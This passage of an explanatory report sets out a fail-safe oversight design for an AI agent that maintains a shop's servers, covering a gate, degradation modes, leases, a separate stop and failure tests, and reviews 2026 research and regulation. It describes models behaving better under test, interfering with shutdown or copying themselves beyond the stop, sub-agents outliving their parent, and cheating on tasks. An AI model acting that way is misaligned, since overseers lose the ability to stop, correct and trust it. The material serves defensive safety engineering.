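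Most of the evidence about spacecraft and aircraft depends on the assumption that a component behaves the same way in a test as in use. A worn bearing turns no more smoothly on a test bench than in orbit, so engineers can measure it on the bench. Self-tests of Airbus computers are informative because a faulty computer doesn't pass on the ground and then misbehave in the air. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its real failure rate could be higher than its test results indicate, however many tests it passes.

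JPL's exclusion of simultaneous faults depends on the same assumption. A model that interferes with shutdown could cause one fault in the payments and another in the stop path, and the two would coincide because the model caused both. The reliability calculation would then be wrong in the same way as the calculation for two monitors with a shared blind spot, but by a larger margin. The closest aerospace design is cyber-safe mode, which accounts for the possibility that the installed software is hostile.

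The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Fewer failures put less strain on every safeguard. But a lower rate in tests is reliable only if the tests show ordinary behaviour, and a designer who relied on it alone would repeat TRW's mistake with Lewis's safe mode.

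### What a simple stop answers

A simple stop outside the agent addresses much of this because it requires no understanding of the model. That is why Yue could end the deletions at the computer without knowing what had gone wrong.

The reply works for unlisted faults, because the owner can stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards. It also works for unreliable reasoning, in the sense that the stop does not depend on the agent's reasoning. It can work for a model that interferes with shutdown, but only if the agent can't reach the stop path. An agent with the password to the company's hosting account could, in principle, change that path or start a second copy elsewhere that the owner's stop button would not control.

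The reply addresses the other differences less well, because something has to trigger a stop. An automatic trigger needs a quantity it can measure, so it can act on the day's total spending but not on whether an email was misleading. A human trigger needs someone to notice the problem, and that person depends on the same monitors, with their shared blind spots, and on test results that may make the model look better than it is. If the agent is paying a fraudster the expected amount on the expected day, the bookkeeper has no reason to press the stop button, even though it works.

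## A worked design for an AI agent whose oversight fails last

A working stop button is little help until someone notices a problem, so designers also have to limit what an agent can do before then. The illustrative design below, assembled from the cases, is for an agent that maintains the servers and databases of a company with an online shop. The agent installs updates, restarts failed services, frees disk space and moves data between databases. Researchers have tested some parts of the design on language-model agents, but nobody has tested the whole.

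The shop can run for a while without the agent. If a disk is 80% full and fills by two percentage points an hour, the engineers have ten hours to deal with it. The agent can therefore usually be fail-safe, as long as the engineers keep their own logins and still know how to do its work.

### Four modes

The agent sends each request to a gate, a small program that holds the server credentials and carries out only what the current mode allows. The agent never logs in to the servers itself.

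| Mode | What the agent may do | What triggers the mode | Oversight that survives | Who may restore a higher mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work | Any change within its permissions; irreversible ones need approval | Normal operation | All | – |
| Reversible actions only | Restart services, add storage, change settings whose old values the gate has saved | More than ten approvals are waiting, or the latest backup fails a test | All | The engineer on duty |
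| Read-only | Read logs, diagnose faults, suggest repairs | The monitor goes silent, or two sources disagree about which database is live | All, but people may have to read the gate's log themselves | The engineer on duty, once the monitor has caught a planted fault |
| Stopped, credentials revoked | Nothing | A person presses stop, the log fails, or the agent tries to get around the gate | The existing log, the stop controls and the engineers' own logins | Two engineers, after a diagnosis |

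Each step down removes the agent's permission to take actions that the remaining checks can't cover. When the reviewers are overloaded, nobody can properly judge a deletion, but the monitor can still catch a bad restart. When the monitor is silent, the agent makes no changes because its actions are unmonitored.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, is more lenient. It blocks only irreversible actions when the agent's permission has lapsed. That lets more work continue, but reversible actions can cause harm in combination. For example, restarting one server is harmless, but restarting all of them at once takes the shop offline. The gate in the worked design therefore limits how many servers the agent can restart at a time, and it treats an action as reversible only if the engineers have tested a way to undo it.

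The agent can move itself down a mode but never up. If it isn't sure which database is live, it can request read-only mode, which the gate grants at once. Moving up requires a login that the agent doesn't have. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply a similar rule to language models that advise chemical plant operators. A model's authority can narrow during an incident, but a model's claim that it needs more isn't grounds for expanding it. They also count holding, checking and escalating as valid actions. That matters for the server agent too, because scoring every step down as a failed task would train it not to step down.

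A drawback of the rule is that an attacker who can confuse the agent can push it into read-only mode during an outage, when the company most wants its help. The engineers then have to do the repairs, which is another reason for them to stay in practice.

### A gate that the model cannot talk around

The gate can enforce the modes only if every change goes through it. The agent therefore has no general-purpose shell, because one harmless-looking script can contain any number of commands. Instead, it gets a list of named operations, such as "restart this service". It reads data through a read-only database account, so the gate doesn't have to check whether a query is safe.

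*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a form called an execution contract, which names the target, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. In the paper's example, an agent has to free space on a backup disk. It finds a folder called "active", takes the word to mean backups still being written, and deletes the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission to run the command, and the command is correctly written. A contract requiring at least one working restore point to remain would give the gate a condition to check.

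The gate also has to check permission at the moment a change takes effect. If an engineer approves a deletion at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:04, a job that checked at 10:03 may still run at 10:05. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested language-model agents in such situations. Notices and status tools helped them follow the rule, but permission can end after an agent last looks, so the service itself must check. He and Yu also tie each approval to the exact change and to the state of the system when the approval was given, so no one can use an old approval after the system has changed.

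### Leases and action budgets

A lease is a permission that expires unless the monitor renews it. It stops the agent when the monitor crashes or the network fails, without anyone having to send a message. The number of changes that the agent can make after the monitor goes silent is at most:

unwatched actions = actions per second × length of lease in seconds

An agent that takes 5 actions a second can take up to 150 during a 30-second lease, while a person might manage two or three. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting the number of actions instead of the time. If each renewal allows 20 actions, the agent has to ask again after 20, however fast it works.

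The server agent's design combines the two limits, and the agent stops at whichever it reaches first. At full speed, it uses up its budget of 20 actions in four seconds. At one change every ten seconds, the budget would last more than three minutes, but the lease ends after three. The drawback is that the agent must renew more often. If each renewal takes 0.2 seconds, an agent at full speed spends about 5% of its time waiting for renewals.

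An action count doesn't measure harm, because one action can delete a database. Irreversible actions therefore need separate approval even when the agent is within its action budget. Riskier permissions can also expire sooner. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent can hold extra permission to read for 60 minutes but extra permission to write for only 20. The service that issued the permission withdraws it, so this works even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

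Whether a lease works depends on two details, and the first is when the countdown starts. Suppose the gate asks for a renewal at 12:00:00 and the monitor grants it at 12:00:02. If the gate counts 30 seconds from its own request and subtracts one second for safety, it stops the agent at 12:00:29. The monitor's countdown ends at 12:00:32, so the monitor never treats the agent as stopped while the agent can still act. *A Deterministic Security Runtime* uses this method.

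The gate sends the monitor the number of its latest log entry, and the monitor can renew the lease only after checking every entry up to that number. If a simple timer renewed the lease instead, it could go on doing so after the monitor had stopped checking, much as happened with Curiosity's watchdog.

### A separate stop and a protected log

The stop button runs on a separate service, in a hosting account the agent can't reach. It first sets the gate to reject every new request, then revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its network access and kills its processes. It blocks new requests first because the later steps take time.

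All of these steps together may still not be enough. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which a controller cancels a task, revokes its login and sees its process exit. But a queue on another machine has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker there can still carry it out. They propose numbering each period of permission. When someone stops the agent, the number goes up, and every connected service refuses work that carries the old number. The controller also has to account for messages still in transit at that point.

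Their system reports that the old permission can have no further effect, that something is still active, or that the result is unknown. It never counts a timeout as success. For the server agent, the engineer's screen might read "stopped", "one backup job still running" or "unknown: no reply from the email service". The Spirit rover's controllers had to use radio beeps to get this kind of information.

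The gate writes each request to the log before carrying it out. The log is in a third account, where the gate can add entries but neither it nor the agent can change or delete them. If the log is full or unreachable, the gate refuses all changes and the agent stops. The database keeps its own record of changes, which the monitor compares with the log. A change that appears only in the database's record means that someone has bypassed the gate.

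The evidence for these parts is uneven.

| Part of the design | Closest evidence | Tested on language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| A gate outside the harness | In Khan's worst-affected setup, 44% of runs let an action through during a pause; with an external gate, none did | Yes |
| A permission check when the change takes effect | Agents in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* followed the rule more often when they received notices | Yes |
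| Several models that review a change | He and Yu's trials on invented server and database changes | Yes, on synthetic cases |
| Leases and action budgets | Parakhin's simulation | No |
| A stop that accounts for leftover work | Zhu and Wang's 17 scripted test cases | No |
| The four modes together | None | No |

Khan's gate added about a millisecond to each change and blocked no legitimate changes in the benchmark episodes. This result holds only if every action passes through the gate. In Parakhin's simulation, a 60-step lease allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, while a budget of 50 actions allowed exactly 50. Because the simulated agents acted at a fixed speed, these results mostly confirm what arithmetic would predict.

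### Stopping halfway through a database migration

Suppose the agent is moving two million customer records to a new database. It copies them in 200 batches of 10,000. If the agent stops partway through a batch, the new database discards that batch and keeps the earlier ones. The old database continues to serve customers, and if a record changes after the agent has copied it, the old database sends the change to the new one.

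Copying is reversible because the engineers can delete the unused copy, so it can continue when overloaded reviewers have put the agent in reversible-only mode. Switching the shop to the new database is the dangerous part, because going back afterward could lose new orders.

The engineers treat the switch to the new database like a spacecraft's critical event. They approve it in advance, and an ordinary script carries it out with a 60-second limit. The agent can request the script but can't change it or mark anything else as critical. If someone presses stop during the switch, the agent loses its access at once, while the script either finishes or undoes its changes. An engineer who decides that a half-finished switch is the smaller risk can press a second button to stop the script too. For a day after the switch, the new database sends a copy of each order to the old one so the engineers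 can still switch back.

### False alarms and overloaded reviewers

Since only people can restore a higher mode, every false alarm takes up someone's time. Suppose the network loses one renewal in a thousand. If the gate tries once per 30-second lease, the agent will drop to read-only needlessly about three times a day. If it tries every eight seconds, three attempts in a row have to fail before the lease runs out. If losses are independent, that would happen about once in 250 years. In practice, network faults tend to last longer than eight seconds, so most of the remaining lapses will be real outages, which the lease is meant to catch.

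When the agent uses up its action budget, it pauses until the monitor renews the budget, then continues in the same mode. The design doesn't treat this as a fault, because if every such pause needed an engineer, the company would soon raise the budget so high that it would be useless.

The reviewers have limited time as well. An engineer who spends three minutes on each approval can handle 20 an hour. If the agent sends 30 requests an hour, ten are waiting after the first hour, and an eleventh waiting request puts the agent in reversible-only mode. It then can't request any more irreversible changes, so the queue stops growing. Requests that expire without an answer count as refusals. As with the invoice agent, related requests reach the engineer as one question, and the stop button bypasses the queue.

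A short queue may also mean that the engineer is approving everything without reading it. The company can plant a harmless but clearly wrong request every week or two and see whether the engineer refuses it.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

The server agent may start other agents, for instance one for each database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how sub-agents can keep working with nobody in charge of them after someone terminates their parent.

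Leases help only if a sub-agent's lease can't outlast its parent's. Suppose each agent renews its child's 30-second lease until its own runs out. A grandchild could then keep working for up to 90 seconds after the monitor fails. Under the rules in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a child's permission can't last longer than its parent's, so all the agents stop within the original 30 seconds. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, uses cryptography to enforce a similar rule, and the service rejects any permission that a sub-agent has tried to widen or extend. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), sub-agents' credentials lapse when the parent's regular signal stops.

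Budgets need the same treatment. If ten sub-agents each had 20 actions, they could make 200 unwatched changes. Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately, so it wouldn't prevent this. The parent therefore has to divide its own remaining actions among them, which caps the total at 20.

A job that the agent scheduled, such as a nightly deletion of old files, can keep running long after the agent has stopped. In this design, scheduled jobs have no credentials of their own and need the gate's approval each time they run. A job that several agents rely on is harder to handle. Zhu and Wang let it continue only if another current permission is sufficient on its own, and they require a record of the change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that researchers have largely not addressed how to withdraw permission through a whole chain of agents.

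### Breaking each part on purpose

Lewis, SOHO and Spirit all had fallbacks that failed in conditions nobody had tested. The company should therefore break each part of the design in turn and check what people can still see and stop. Khan's tests are a good model because he decided before each run what would count as a failure, and recorded the moment when an action took effect.

The engineers set up a copy of the system with invented customer data. A script takes the model's place and requests five harmless, numbered changes a second. One engineer breaks a part of the system. Another, who doesn't know which part is broken, has to describe what is happening and stop the agent from a phone. A separate program counts the changes that reach the database.

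| Part to disable | How | The design passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Make the script request forbidden changes and retry after each refusal | None takes effect, and the log shows every attempt |
| Context window | Run the real model until compaction drops "don't touch payroll" | The gate still refuses changes to payroll |
| Harness | Freeze it during a change | The stop works, and the screen doesn't read "stopped" too early |
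| Gate | Kill it | No changes get through, and the engineers' own logins work |
| Monitor | Crash it | At most 20 more changes take effect, and the agent is read-only within 30 seconds |
| Monitor, still running | Make it approve everything | Someone notices that it has missed a planted fault |
| Log | Fill its disk | The agent stops, and people can read the earlier entries |
| Engineer's login | Let it expire | The emergency login can stop the agent |
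| Chat and phone app | Block both | An alert reaches a second person, who can stop the agent another way |
| Parent agent | Stop it while sub-agents and a scheduled job are waiting | None of them makes a change after 30 seconds |

These ten tests make 45 pairs. The engineers can start with pairs of failures that an attacker could cause together or that are likely to share a cause, such as the failures of a monitor and a chat service that use the same cloud provider.

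Passing a test once is weak evidence, because some faults appear only if a stop arrives at a particular moment. If the engineers repeat a test 60 times at random moments without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. They should repeat the tests every month and after any change to the model, the scripts or the logins, because a change can break a safeguard that used to work, as a script edit did to SOHO's emergency mode.

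The plan tests the stop path far better than the monitor's judgement. A script can show that the gate blocks a forbidden deletion, but not that the monitor will flag a permitted change that is a bad idea.

### Three proposals from 2026

He and Yu's system addresses that question of judgement. Several models review each proposed change, and riskier changes go to larger panels of up to seven. The reviewers come from different model families and have different jobs, such as checking security or backups. Some can veto a change, but none can carry one out. Their only network access is a controlled link to their models.

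The trials used invented changes to servers, databases and access rules, so they are close to this agent's work. When the proposing model checked its own changes, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones. Fixed rules alone let through 34.7%. The mixed panel approved 0.3%, about two of 600 trials, and wrongly rejected 3.1% of safe changes. A typical review took between 1.5 and 4 seconds.

The diversity of models seems to have mattered more than the number of reviewers. Panels of the same size that used only one model approved 21.0% of unsafe changes, no better than self-review. But that model was small, so its quality may explain part of the gap. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors coincided completely, the mixed panel's rate rose to 8.4%. If the server agent proposed one unsafe change a week, the mixed panel would approve one about every six years at its original rate and every 12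 weeks at 8.4%.

The 600 trials came from only 120 scenarios, which He and Yu wrote and labelled themselves. They didn't measure human reviewers, and they assumed a typical human review takes 12 minutes. They also say companies still need an emergency override for when the panel can't meet. In the server design, the panel could screen irreversible changes before an engineer sees them. At 200 proposals a day, a 3.1% rate of false rejections would mean about six needless refusals daily.

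*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks by when the information they need becomes available. The first layer checks a plan against the user's instructions and the rules. The second checks whether the agent may act under current conditions, and the third monitors the action as it happens. Each layer assumes the previous one has worked and gives the next a guarantee with a stated probability.

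The layers check different things, so all three have to work. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that the whole run is safe is at least:

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

Up to 3% of runs could therefore be unsafe. Multiplying the failure rates, which gives one in a million, would make sense only if the layers were three chances to catch the same error.

The second layer resembles the mode ladder. It sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it can work before the next check, and it tightens these limits when conditions worsen. But the proposal comes from a position paper that presents no working system. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably for language-model agents. A company would have to measure them again whenever it changed the model, and the method doesn't cover groups of agents.

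*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) goes further in limiting the model's role. In the GURU system, which the company MSBAI built for engineering and space operations, learned models suggest actions, a rules engine can veto them, and a trusted physical calculation makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a language model should make no consequential safety decisions, because a second model that checks the first may share its blind spots.

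Their results mostly measure how well the system gets work done. In simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of runs that reached a stable answer rose from under 1% to 74%. Removing the rules engine made one measure of quality 13 points worse. These figures support the division of labour but don't measure whether people could still stop the system after part of it failed. Grosvenor and colleagues also say that some of their applications are less mature than others, and several parts of the nuclear reactor application are still research goals.

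The server agent can't use a physical law to determine whether the company still needs a file, but some of its other questions can be tested reliably. For example, before the gate deletes an old backup, a script can restore the newest one on a spare machine and count the records. The company should use such tests wherever they exist and use the panel of models only for the rest.

### Microsoft's draft code and the EU AI Act

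The gate and the stop button are meant to work whatever the model does, but they are easier to use if the model cooperates. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is a statement of intent and not evidence of how any model behaves.

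The second rule would help the server agent most. A model that accepts the gate's refusal to delete files and reports that the disk is still full gives the gate fewer chances to fail than one that tries 50 other ways to free the space. The company should still test the gate with a script that keeps trying other ways after each refusal.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these features in "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively, including by interrupting it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Neither article prescribes leases, modes or an order in which functions should fail.

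An amending law has postponed both articles. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the first date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

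An agent that maintains an ordinary shop's servers would probably not be high-risk, but a similar agent at a large data centre might be, because Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Its owner would need to show that the stop leaves the system in a safe state. The migration example suggests that the owner couldn't show this for the stop button alone, because whether the state is safe depends on what the agent was doing when someone pressed the button.
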